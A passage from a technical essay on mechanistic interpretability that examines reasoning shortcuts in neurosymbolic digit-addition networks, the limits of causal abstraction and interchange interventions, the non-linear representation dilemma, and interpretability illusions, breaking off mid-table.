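Shortcuts also differ from harmless relabelling. In an ordinary network, no rule fixes which number stands for which digit. For example, one unit could store d₁ + 1 and another d₂ − 1, and the output could add them. For inputs 3 and 5, both units hold 4. If we copy the first unit from a run on 7 and 0, where it holds 8, the output becomes 8 + 4 = 12, which is 7 + 5, as the algorithm requires. The swap works for every pair of inputs, and the translation between network and algorithm records that a 4 in the first unit means 3.

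DeepProbLog's rule always treats a reading of 4 as the number 4, as would a second program that reused the readings to multiply the digits. Even a consistent renaming of the digits is therefore a shortcut under the definition of Marconato and colleagues. Causal abstraction, by contrast, accepts a renaming as long as one translation works for all inputs.

With a reasoning shortcut, the network computes its answer from wrong intermediate values. This is a separate problem from a fault in the test, where a very flexible alignment map can make the network appear to use a variable it doesn't use.

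### How many shortcuts addition allows

A sum y of two digits comes from y + 1 ordered pairs if y is at most 9, and from 19 − y pairs otherwise. For example, 0 and 18 each come from one pair, 13 comes from six, and 9 comes from ten.

To count shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues consider every possible map α from the true digits to a pair of readings, α₁ and α₂. They keep the maps that give the right sum on the whole support, the set of digit pairs that occur in training:

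number of perfect maps = Σ 1[ α₁ + α₂ = d₁ + d₂ for every (d₁, d₂) in the support ]

The sum runs over all maps α. One of the perfect maps reads every digit correctly, and the rest are shortcuts.

Suppose the network predicts the two digits jointly, using both images for each. Then α can treat each of the 100 pairs separately. Each of the nine pairs that add up to 8 has nine acceptable readings, which gives 9⁹, or about 387 million, combinations for that sum. Multiplying over all 19 sums gives about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ perfect maps, and all but one are shortcuts. More data would not reduce this number, because this count is for data in which every pair already occurs.

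The result is completely different if the network reads each image without seeing the other. In that case α₁ depends only on d₁ and α₂ only on d₂. The condition α₁(d₁) + α₂(d₂) = d₁ + d₂ can be rearranged as

α₁(d₁) − d₁ = d₂ − α₂(d₂)

The left side doesn't depend on d₂ and the right side doesn't depend on d₁, so both must equal a constant δ. The first reading is then always d₁ + δ. Readings must lie between 0 and 9, and both 0 and 9 occur as first digits, so δ is 0 and every reading is correct. If one shared classifier reads both images, the proof is shorter, because the classifier can only get 3 + 3 = 6 by reading a 3 as a 3.

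MNIST-Addition has an astronomical number of shortcuts or none, depending on the architecture, so the two claims in the literature are compatible. Marconato and colleagues confirmed both by experiment. For each of three methods, they trained networks on all 100 digit combinations until they had 30 networks with a likelihood of at least 0.95. When the networks predicted both digits jointly, 96.7% of those trained with DeepProbLog had learned a shortcut, compared with 82.9% for Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. The last two methods penalise a network during training when its digits don't fit the sum. When the architecture processed the two digits separately, none of the networks had a shortcut.

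Most neural networks process their inputs jointly. The ordinary classifier that Manhaeve and colleagues compared with DeepProbLog receives both images together, and a language model combines information across positions starting in its first layer. A correct sum is therefore weak evidence about the intermediate digits in these networks.

Swaps provide much better evidence. Suppose a network reads (3, 5) as (2, 6) but reads (4, 4) correctly. If we copy the first reading from (4, 4) into the run on (3, 5), the network adds 4 and 6 and outputs 10, while the algorithm gives 4 + 5 = 9. If all 100 pairs can serve as base and source, no joint shortcut can pass every swap of the first reading. It would pass only if the error in the source's first reading cancelled the error in the base's second reading for every choice of base and source. Both errors would then be constant, and the argument about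 δ shows that they are zero.

### Networks trained on every combination

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, compared two designs that process each image on its own. One shares a classifier between the two images, and the other trains an independent classifier for each position. By the argument above, neither design allows a shortcut for addition once the training data contain every combination.

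Xu trained ten networks of each design on 6,000 random pairs, with only the sum as a label. Xu then tested each network on 2,000 new pairs, 20 for each of the 100 combinations. A parallel experiment used the product of the digits as the label. The table gives the totals over the ten networks.

| Label and design | Answer right | Both digits right | Right answers with a wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
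| Sum, shared classifier | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0 of 20,000 |
| Sum, separate classifiers | 96.6% | 96.6% | 1 of 20,000 |
| Product, shared classifier | 97.5% | 97.0% | 94 of 20,000 |
| Product, separate classifiers | 96.8% | 96.3% | 101 of 20,000 |

When a network got a sum right, it had also read both digits correctly, except in one case where it read a 2 and a 7 as a 7 and a 2. Random misreadings would produce about as many exceptions. At these error rates, a network should misread both digits in about five of 20,000 pairs, and the two errors would cancel perhaps one time in ten.

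All the hidden errors in the product experiments occurred when the product was 0. For example, a network read 0 and 1 as 0 and 3. Xu explains this with the formula for the probability of a zero product:

P(0) = 1 − (1 − p₁(0))(1 − p₂(0))

Once the network is confident that one image shows a 0, this probability is close to 1 however it reads the other image, so training does almost nothing to correct that other reading. Xu then retrained the networks on a scrambled version of multiplication in which 7 has the role of 0, and all 33 hidden errors occurred where the answer was 7.

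Xu calls each of these errors a reasoning shortcut, using the term more loosely than Marconato and colleagues, who define a shortcut as a wrong way of reading the digits that still gets every training label right. Multiplication has no such shortcuts if the network reads each image separately and every combination occurs, because 1 × 1 = 1 forces it to read a 1 correctly, and 1 × b = b then does the same for every other digit. The 195 errors are better described as isolated misreadings that can't be detected from the label. Far fewer misreadings go undetected in addition, because changing a single digit always changes the sum.

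### When the label is only a remainder

Even with a shared classifier and complete data, a network can learn to misclassify digits if the rule discards information. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) used the remainder (d₁ + d₂) mod k as the label. With k = 9, the digits 0 and 9 leave the same remainder. A network that classifies every 9 as a 0 therefore gets every label right, but it classifies only 90% of the digits correctly and gets the ordinary sum right only for the 81 of 100 pairs that contain no 9.

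More generally, a network might learn the remainder of each digit and then guess among the digits that share it. It would read k digits out of ten correctly on average. The table compares this figure with the digit accuracy Takemura and Inoue measured for DeepProbLog after training on 25,600 examples, averaged over ten runs.

| k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
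| Expected from the remainder alone | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| DeepProbLog | 9.2% | 29.2% | 39.2% | 11.9% | 55.8% | 71.3% | 78.8% | 89.5% | 3.1% |

For six of the nine values of k, the two rows differ by less than five points. These networks seem to have learned about as much as they could from the labels. Takemura and Inoue also measured how often the two readings added up to the correct ordinary sum, before taking the remainder, and found the same overall trend as for digit accuracy.

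The exceptions are 2, 5 and 10, where none of the seven methods tested classified more than 18% of the digits correctly. All three numbers divide 10, so the ten digits are spread evenly over the possible remainders. As long as the network assigns equal probability to all ten digits for one image, every label is equally likely, whatever it predicts for the other image. Gradient descent then has no gradient to follow at the start of training. This probably explains the failures, but nobody has tested it on these networks.

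With k = 10, the label is the last digit of the sum, as in the ones column of column addition. For a shared classifier, the only wrong reading that gets all these labels right adds 5 to every digit and drops any ten. For example, 3 and 4 become 8 and 9, whose sum, 17, has the same last digit as 3 + 4. This would be a shortcut in DeepProbLog but a harmless relabelling in an ordinary network, because swapping either stored digit there would still give the last digit that the algorithm predicts.

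### Gaps in the training data

If the training data lacks some digit combinations, shortcuts can return even in networks that read each image separately. The earlier argument fixed δ by comparing pairs that share a digit in the same position. For example, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same first digit, so they must have the same δ. But 0 + 0 and 2 + 3 share no digit in either position. If no chain of other training pairs connects them, each can have its own δ.

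How the digit pairs connect matters more than how many there are. The 19 pairs that contain at least one 0 are enough to determine all the digits, because they link every first digit to every second digit. If both digits share a classifier, the ten pairs 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are enough.

The 16 digit combinations in MNIST-EvenOdd, a benchmark that Marconato and colleagues used, are not enough to ensure that a network identifies the digits correctly. Eight contain only even digits and the other eight only odd ones, so a network can mistake even digits for odd ones and vice versa, and still get all the sums right. For instance, 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both equal 12. All the networks in this experiment processed the two digits separately. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine missed and false identifications into one number from 0 to 100.

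| Method | Score on sums | Score on digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

Random guessing would label about one digit in ten correctly. Scores this close to zero mean that the networks distinguish the digits well but assign them the wrong labels.

Marconato and colleagues tried several remedies. Labelling some of the digits, on its own, left DeepProbLog's digit score at 0.1. The score rose to 88.0 when they added a term that encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often, and to 96.2 when they also required it to reconstruct the images. The same remedies never raised Semantic Loss's score above 61.5, so a remedy that works for one method may fail for another.

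Training on a second task with the same digits was more reliable. In an experiment with only three combinations, networks trained on the sums with Semantic Loss scored 99.5 on sums and 0.0 on digits. When the networks had to predict both the sum and the product, all three methods scored at least 98.3 on digits. The sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers, though not their order.

### A network that knows four sums

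The effect of such gaps on a swap test is easiest to see in a very small case. MNIST-Half, a benchmark that Takemura and Inoue used, has only four combinations in its original form: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Suppose a network reads 0 and 1 correctly but reads a 2 as a 3, a 3 as a 2, and a 4 as a 3. It then computes

- 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1, as it should
- 3 + 2 = 5 for the pictures of 2 and 3
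- 3 + 3 = 6 for the pictures of 2 and 4

All four answers are correct. If the network can use only the digits 0 to 4, just two other ways of reading them get all four sums right. One is the correct reading, and the other reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2.

Takemura and Inoue did not apply interchange interventions to these networks, but we can calculate the results for this one. Using each of the four training inputs as both base and source gives 16 ordered pairs. For each pair, we copy the reading of the first digit from source to base. The new input combines the source's first digit with the base's second. The table shows the network's answer for each combination, with the algorithm's answer in brackets.

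| | Second digit 0 | Second digit 1 | Second digit 3 | Second digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit 0 | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| First digit 2 | 3 (2) | 4 (3) | 5 (5) | 6 (6) |

Each first digit occurs in two of the four inputs, so each cell stands for two of the 16 pairs. The network gives the right answer for the four combinations it was trained on and the wrong answer for the other four. Its IIA is 100% if we count only swaps that produce a training combination, and 50% over all 16 pairs.

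The 100% score is even weaker evidence than it looks, because every swap within the training combinations replaces a 0 with a 0 or a 2 with a 2, which never changes the algorithm's answer. A location with no effect on the output would also score 100% on these swaps, and 50% over all 16 pairs.

Copying the second digit instead is a better test, because some of the swaps within the support change the answer. If the base is 2 + 3 and the source is 2 + 4, the answer should change from 5 to 6. The network represents both the base's 2 and the source's 4 as 3, so it adds 3 + 3 and correctly outputs 6. All eight swaps within the support succeed, including four that change the answer, while a location with no effect would score 50%. The network therefore passes a meaningful test with wrong values for both digits. Over all 16 pairs, the score falls to 50% again, compared with 25% for a location with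 no effect.

A probe wouldn't reveal the problem either. In the training data, the first digit is always 0 or 2, which the network encodes as 0 and 3. The second digit is 0, 1, 3 or 4, which it encodes as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Within each position, the network encodes different digits differently, so a probe trained separately on each position could recover the true digits perfectly. The network encodes both 2 and 4 as 3, but in the training data 2 appears only as the first digit and 4 only as the second.

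A network that has the wrong concepts can therefore pass a test limited to digit combinations found in training. The swaps that expose the error take both base and source from the training images but combine their digits in new ways. Researchers may still have reasons to avoid these swaps, since an unfamiliar combination can put an ordinary network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

Failures outside the support are also harder to interpret in an ordinary network. In DeepProbLog, the addition rule is fixed, so a wrong answer to 0 + 3 must come from misreading a digit. An ordinary network might read both digits correctly but fail because its later layers never learned to add 0 and 3. The pattern of wrong answers can help distinguish these explanations. If the network answers 2, 3, 3 and 4 for the four unseen combinations in the table, all of its answers match those of an algorithm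 that adds the misread digits, which would be strong evidence for a shortcut.

### What training finds on the four-sum benchmark

The counts show which readings are possible but don't predict which ones a network will learn. Takemura and Inoue trained several systems on the original four sums and on versions with extra sums. The table shows how many test digits from 0 to 4 each system read correctly, averaged over ten runs. NeurASP is another system that combines a digit reader with a logic program. One version of NeurASP lists the allowed digit pairs for each sum, and the other states the addition rule. The matrix method, Takemura and Inoue's own, encodes the rules as matrices.

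| Method | Four sums | With 0 + 2 added | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, listed pairs | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, addition rule | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the test images for these five digits. A network using the shortcut above would read only 0 and 1 correctly, so we would expect it to score about 41%, which is close to three of the scores in the first column.

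In principle, adding 0 + 2 = 2 to the training sums is enough to determine every digit. Since 0 + 0 = 0 fixes the reading of a 0, the new sum fixes the 2, and then 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 fix the 3 and the 4. NeurASP with listed pairs reached 97.4% once this sum was added, but the version with the addition rule stayed at 41.1%. Its networks must therefore have got some training sums wrong. They had failed to find the correct solution rather than learned a shortcut, which would have got all the training sums right.

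The same distinction between learning a shortcut and failing to learn the task applies to DeepProbLog's digit accuracy of 0.2%. A network that answers 0 + 0 correctly must read both zeros correctly, and zeros are about 19% of the test images, so its digit accuracy would be far above 0.2%. DeepProbLog must therefore have answered many of the training sums wrongly too. Takemura and Inoue treat its score as a failure to resist shortcuts, but they report only digit accuracy for this benchmark, which can't distinguish the two cases without the accuracy on the sums.

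### Restricted inputs and the mechanism behind them

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related argument with an even smaller model. The model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It copies x₁ to an inner node and from there to the output, while x₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) ever occur.

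A researcher proposes a simpler description with one input, one inner node and one output, and wrongly matches its input to x₂. All the values in the model and the description agree on both permitted inputs. Setting the inner node to 0 or 1 also has the same effect in both, so the description qualifies as a causal abstraction. But on the input (1, 0), the description predicts an output of 0, while the model outputs 1.

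Copying only x₂ from (1, 1) into (0, 0) would expose the mistake, because the description predicts that the output will change, but it doesn't. However, this creates the input (0, 1), which is outside the permitted set, just as 0 + 3 is outside the four training sums. In both cases, the conclusion depends on whether the researcher allows interventions that combine inputs in new ways.

One commenter replied that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. Given any abstraction that holds on a finite set of inputs, one can construct a second network that behaves identically on that set but breaks the abstraction on one further input. The post's author agreed and found this unsurprising, but said the main objection was that the description misrepresents the mechanism even on the two permitted inputs. The failure to generalise to (1, 0) only makes this visible.

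Another commenter argued that explanations of typical behaviour are still useful if they state the conditions under which they hold, such as x₁ = x₂. The author replied that such a condition makes the predictions correct but does not make the description a good account of the mechanism.

The four-sum network supports the author's point. If we restrict the inputs to the four training sums, "read the two digits and add them" predicts every answer. But the network still reads a 2 as a 3 on those inputs, and the error appears when another calculation uses the same readings. For the pictures of 2 and 4, multiplying the readings gives 9 instead of 8.

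## Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm to any network

A reasoning shortcut is a fault in the network, but a very flexible alignment map can also make the test itself misleading. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues develop this into an argument that causal abstraction is not enough to explain a network. The argument has four steps:

1. Networks may store variables non-linearly, in ways that no set of directions can isolate.
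2. A test for such variables has to allow non-linear alignment maps.
3. With no limit on the maps, and under mild assumptions, some map perfectly aligns any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task.
4. A perfect score therefore gives no information about the network unless the researcher restricts the maps.

### Non-linear storage and non-linear maps

Networks compute non-linear functions, so they don't necessarily store values along straight lines. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a clear exception to linear storage that Csordás and colleagues found in 2024. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the vector. If a symbol occurred twice, both copies lay on the same line, so swapping that direction would change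 both.

The evidence from large language models is weaker. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues cite nine studies as growing evidence that models go beyond linear representations. One is Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on the number helix, but a helix fits inside a linear subspace, so DAS can still swap it. Geiger and colleagues know of no case where a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

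The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. It works with any alignment map φ that has an inverse. A swap of a variable s works as it does in DAS, with φ in place of the rotation and its inverse, φ⁻¹, to convert back:

h′ = φ⁻¹( s-coordinates of φ(h_s), other coordinates of φ(h_b) )

If φ leaves the hidden state unchanged, the intervention swaps whole neurons. Any choice of which functions to allow for φ reflects an assumption about how networks store information, and allowing every invertible function is the weakest such assumption.

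### Why a perfect map always exists

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own, with at least one to spare in every layer.
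- The network solves the task.

A network that adds three digits in a single step illustrates the proof. Its hidden state consists of two numbers, the total t = x + y + z and a label u = 100x + 10y + z, which identifies the input. The output is t rounded to the nearest whole number, and u has no effect on it. The hidden state is (6, 123) for the base input 1, 2, 3 and (12, 750) for the source input 7, 5, 0.

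Suppose we want this network to pass the test for (x + y) + z. We define φ so that it turns every ordinary hidden state into two copies of the label:

φ(6, 123) = (123, 123)  
φ(12, 750) = (750, 750)

The first coordinate will stand for s = x + y. A value of 750 there translates to 7 + 5 = 12. Swapping s from the source into the base gives the pair (750, 123), which no input produces on its own. We are therefore free to choose which hidden state φ⁻¹ assigns to it. The algorithm requires 12 + 3 = 15, so we choose a state that makes the network output 15:

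φ⁻¹(750, 123) = (15, 1,750,123)

The second number is a 1 followed by both labels, which keeps this state different from all the others, as an invertible map requires. We do the same for each of the 999,000 pairs that mix two different inputs, and extend φ to the remaining hidden states. The network now passes the test on all one million pairs of inputs, with an IIA of 100%.

To make the network appear to compute x + (y + z) instead, we assign the same pair a state with t = 6. For (x + z) + y, we assign it a state with t = 9. The network hasn't changed, and it never computes 12 + 3. We did that addition when we defined the map. A rotation couldn't do this, because no single direction gives the right answer for every pair, and swapping both directions copies the source's total, 12.

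The general proof applies the same argument to each layer in turn, using the spare neuron to carry the information that identifies the input. There are always unused hidden states left, because the inputs are countable and each answer has uncountably many hidden states.

If hidden states don't stay distinct, the test can still reject some algorithms. In the hand-built network with units x + y, z and x + y, the inputs 4, 5, 6 and 5, 4, 6 produce the same hidden state, although y + z is 11 for the first and 10 for the second. No map can recover y + z from that state, so the test can reject x + (y + z). But large networks may rarely discard information so completely. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives every input a different hidden state. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two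 identical hidden states.

### Maps learned for trained and random networks

The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. For the non-linear ones they used reversible neural networks, whose layers have exact inverses, and made them more powerful by adding or widening layers. They measured IIA on swaps kept out of the training data.

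They began by repeating the first DAS experiment, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects are alike. The trained network had three layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99% of questions correctly. When the map was a rotation, the scores for the algorithms that use one or both equality relations dropped sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiment. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, the scores were almost perfect in every layer. The drop therefore seems to reflect the limits of rotations, rather than the point where the network stops representing the relations separately, as it had first appeared.

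In networks with random weights, which can't do the task, the most complex map still scored over 80% for both relations in the first layer. This was the best of five runs, and guessing would score about 50%.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in each model's middle layer.

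| Task | Network | Can do the task? | IIA with non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Small network, trained | Yes | Almost perfect in all layers |
| Equality | Small network, random weights | No | Over 80% in the first layer |
| Names | Pythia 160M and 410M, trained | Yes | Almost perfect |
| Names | Pythia 31M and 70M, trained | No | Lower than with random weights |
| Names | All Pythia sizes, random weights | No | 100% |

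A model that can't do the task violates the theorem's last assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain its high score. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the model gives its usual wrong answers. But when a swap combines coordinates from two different prompts, the map can send them to a hidden state that happens to produce the required name, and IIA scores only these swapped runs.

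The 410M model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost 100% throughout training, including before the first step. The scores for rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy during training and were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

Even the non-linear maps failed to fit one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object in the equality task. Its IIA stayed at about 50%. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on them, presumably by memorising them, but one trained on 1,280,000 didn't exceed 55% even on its training examples. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the reversible network was too small for the complicated map that the theorem describes.

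The resulting problem is known as the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, but if they allow more powerful maps, they have no principled way to decide how much of a high score is due to the map. Earlier work on probes had the same problem, because a powerful classifier could learn the answer by itself, and researchers never agreed on a solution.

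### Several algorithms in one network

Even without powerful maps, more than one algorithm may get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm for XOR combines simpler logical operations, such as "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1".

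They took two candidate algorithms and tried every way of assigning their inner variables to groups of neurons. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, first finding 85 parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting each neuron in them as a logical operation. These parts had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

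When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations.

Méloux and colleagues count two alignments as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and some of these conflicts seem harmless. For example, a network that computes x + y in one layer and passes it to the next has the sum in both places, so an alignment to either layer is right. It is a more serious problem when two different algorithms get perfect scores on the same network. The alignments that produce these scores use whole neurons, so a rule that permits only linear maps would not exclude them.

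Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. Méloux and colleagues point out that IIA checks less than full causal abstraction, which also requires an account of the parts of the network that the algorithm leaves out. They suggest that stricter tests of this kind could help. They also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different basic entities but make the same predictions.

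### Restricting the maps

One response to the dilemma is to reject the second step of the argument, that a test has to allow every kind of non-linear map. If we know how networks represent information, we can allow only the maps consistent with that. The best argument for linear maps is that a network's next layer usually begins by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix. This multiplication can extract a value stored along a direction, whereas decoding the labels in the three-digit example would take further computation. Geiger and colleagues call this a decent heuristic for what later parts of a system can easily use.

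The Pythia results provide some support for the linear hypothesis. Rotations scored well only once the model had learned the task, while powerful maps scored well from the start. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the hypothesis, but that they can't formally justify the intuition. However, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task.

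This response doesn't refute the theorem, and it makes the result depend on an assumption that the test can't check. If the assumption is wrong for a variable, the test will miss that variable, as rotations would miss the symbols in the recurrent networks. Linear maps can also produce false positives. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues still recommend more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers rigorously check whether the causal pathways are genuine.

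### Requiring success on new inputs

Another response is that a perfect score can still be informative, even though a perfect map always exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because it relies on complete knowledge of the network and its hidden states. If a researcher learns a map from some inputs and tests it on others, the map has to do more than memorise to score well.

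On the names task, the learned map had low IIA when the test prompts used names that had not appeared in the training prompts. This is the best evidence that the requirement rules out some maps. In the earlier experiments with Alpaca, directions learned from a copy of the model with random weights also failed completely on new prompts.

Holding back a random sample of inputs isn't enough, because the maps for random Pythia models also succeeded on unseen test examples. The new inputs need to differ more from those used to fit the map. For small tasks, there may be no inputs left to hold back. XOR has only four input combinations, and a complete test of adding three digits uses all 1,000.

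A map can also generalise by learning the algorithm itself. The map for the three-digit network can be written as a table with a million entries, all generated by a short rule. The rule takes x′ and y′ from the source's label and z from the base's, then chooses a state whose total is x′ + y′ + z. A flexible map that learned this rule from half of the digit combinations could pass the test on the other half, even though the network computes the total in a single step. Testing on new inputs therefore works well for detecting maps that memorise, but less well for detecting maps that do the addition themselves.

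### Does every system implement every computation?

Philosophers had already faced a similar problem. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others suggested that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping matches the system's successive states with those of the computation. Putnam himself in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes implementation trivial, because such mappings are too easy to find. For example, if we label three successive states of a rock "4, 5, 6", "9, 6" and "15", then on this account the rock has added three digits.

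The usual reply is to require more than a matching sequence, because we can't tell from our labels what the rock would have done with 1, 2, 3. David Chalmers proposed in 1996 that the system must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those in the computation. Geiger and colleagues make this idea precise. On their account, a system implements a computation if we can apply an invertible translation to the system's variables so that the computation is a constructive abstraction of the result. Whether a system meets this condition depends on which translations we permit, which could be only linear functions or any invertible function.

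They see the theorem as an even stronger form of the old objection, because it holds even when the map must meet the causal requirement. If the class contains all translations, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They are inclined to accept this, but they deny that it makes passing the test uninformative. Even an unnatural map shows how to intervene on the network so that it behaves as the algorithm predicts, and how to change one variable while leaving the others alone. They compare the theorem to Conant and Ashby's 1970 result that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, which people usually present as a positive finding.

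The map does control the network's output, but this may reveal very little about the network. In the three-digit example, the map makes the network output 15, but we could have done the same by calculating 12 + 3 and writing 15 into t. Similarly, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states that an exact transformation establishes that two models agree under corresponding interventions, but not where the detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one.

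Geiger and colleagues deal with this by separating implementation from explanation. They describe a circuit for the equality task that computes whether the first pair matches, but ignores that result and works out the final answer directly from all four objects. A translation can turn this circuit into the algorithm that compares the two relations, but to change the first relation, we have to rewire the part that computes the answer so that it responds only to the second pair. Most people would hesitate to say that the circuit uses the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this hesitation is really about whether the algorithm explains the circuit's behaviour well.

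Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child compares relations between pairs of shapes and faces, we expect the child to manage pairs of arrows as well. That prediction holds only if seeing the arrows produces the right values in the same internal variables, which is unlikely if those variables exist only under a contrived map. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

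They also say that contrived maps were strikingly difficult to learn in the experiments on the theorem. That is true of the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but not of the equality relations or the order of names, for which reversible networks learned successful maps even when the tested network's weights were random.

They hold that part of a system represents something only if it carries the relevant information, the system uses that information, and the part could get it wrong. The last condition raises a further difficulty. Suppose a network adds correctly except that it treats 7 + 5 as 13. An algorithm with the same exception describes the network perfectly, and by that standard the network makes no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents 7 + 5, we need a reason beyond perfect alignment to prefer ordinary addition, which fits slightly less well but is simpler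 and probably more useful for prediction.

The choice of maps also remains open. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary with the task and the kind of system, and they don't propose any for networks that add. Until a researcher specifies which maps are allowed, the claim that a network implements (x + y) + z may be true of every network that gets the sums right.

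## Linear alignments that join unrelated directions: the case of the carry

A linear map can't store a million separate answers, so allowing only linear maps looks like a safe response to the dilemma. But even a rotation can join two parts of a hidden state that the network keeps apart. This may have happened in the two-neuron network that served to introduce DAS:

h₁ = (x + y + z)/√2  
h₂ = (x + y − z)/√2  
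output = √2 · h₁

Swaps along the direction (1, 1)/√2, where the component is x + y, passed the test for (x + y) + z on every pair of inputs. Yet h₂ has no effect on the output. All 1,000 sums stay correct when we set it to zero on every input.

However, the swap stops working. With h₂ at zero, the hidden state is (4.24, 0) for the base input 1, 2, 3 and (10.61, 0) for the source input 4, 5, 6. Their components along (1, 1)/√2 are 3 and 7.5. The swap therefore raises the output by 4.5, from 6 to 10.5, but the algorithm requires 12.

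The missing 1.5 came from h₂. If T stands for x + y + z and D for x + y − z, the output after the original swap is

T + ½(T′ − T) + ½(D′ − D)

where T′ and D′ are the source's values. For the source 4, 5, 6 this is 6 + 4.5 + 1.5 = 12. For the source 7, 5, 0 it is 6 + 3 + 6 = 15, so two thirds of the change comes from a neuron that the output never uses. In a normal run, nothing carries this information from h₂ to the output. The swap itself copies it into h₁.

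The same thing happens in the hand-built network that adds h₁ = x + y to h₂ = z, which does store x + y, so this result does not show that the swap created x + y. (We can leave out the network's unused third unit.) The output depends only on h₁ + h₂, so we can remove the difference h₁ − h₂ by giving both units their average value, and every sum stays right. This leaves the base's hidden state at (3, 3) but changes the source's from (9, 6) to (7.5, 7.5). Copying h₁ from the source to the base now gives (7.5, 3) and an output of 10.5.

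The numbers agree because the two networks differ only in their axes. The first network's neurons are the sum and the difference of the second's units, divided by √2. Nothing after this layer distinguishes the networks. We can call x + y an illusion in the first network only if we assume that individual neurons are the network's real parts.

### The dispute over ignored directions

Researchers had this argument about language models before anyone raised it about addition. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned that a swap can produce the intended change in a model's output by activating a path the model doesn't normally use. They illustrated this with a network that copies a number q to its output. Its three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, hold q, 0 and q, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃.

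The third unit copies q to the output. The first also contains q but is "disconnected", meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is "dormant", meaning it could change the output but is zero for every input. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns the hidden state (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ gives the same output. The swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 reads the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and writes it into the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

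Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the names task later used with the Pythia models, in which the right answer is the name that appears only once. The variable was whether that name comes first or second. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little to this task. The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then uses a matrix to map them to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. They ran DAS on the 3,072 numbers, and separately on the layer's output hidden state.

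The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the average log-odds of the right name over the other name. At 100%, the model favors neither name on average. The last column shows how often the model switched to the other name.

| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
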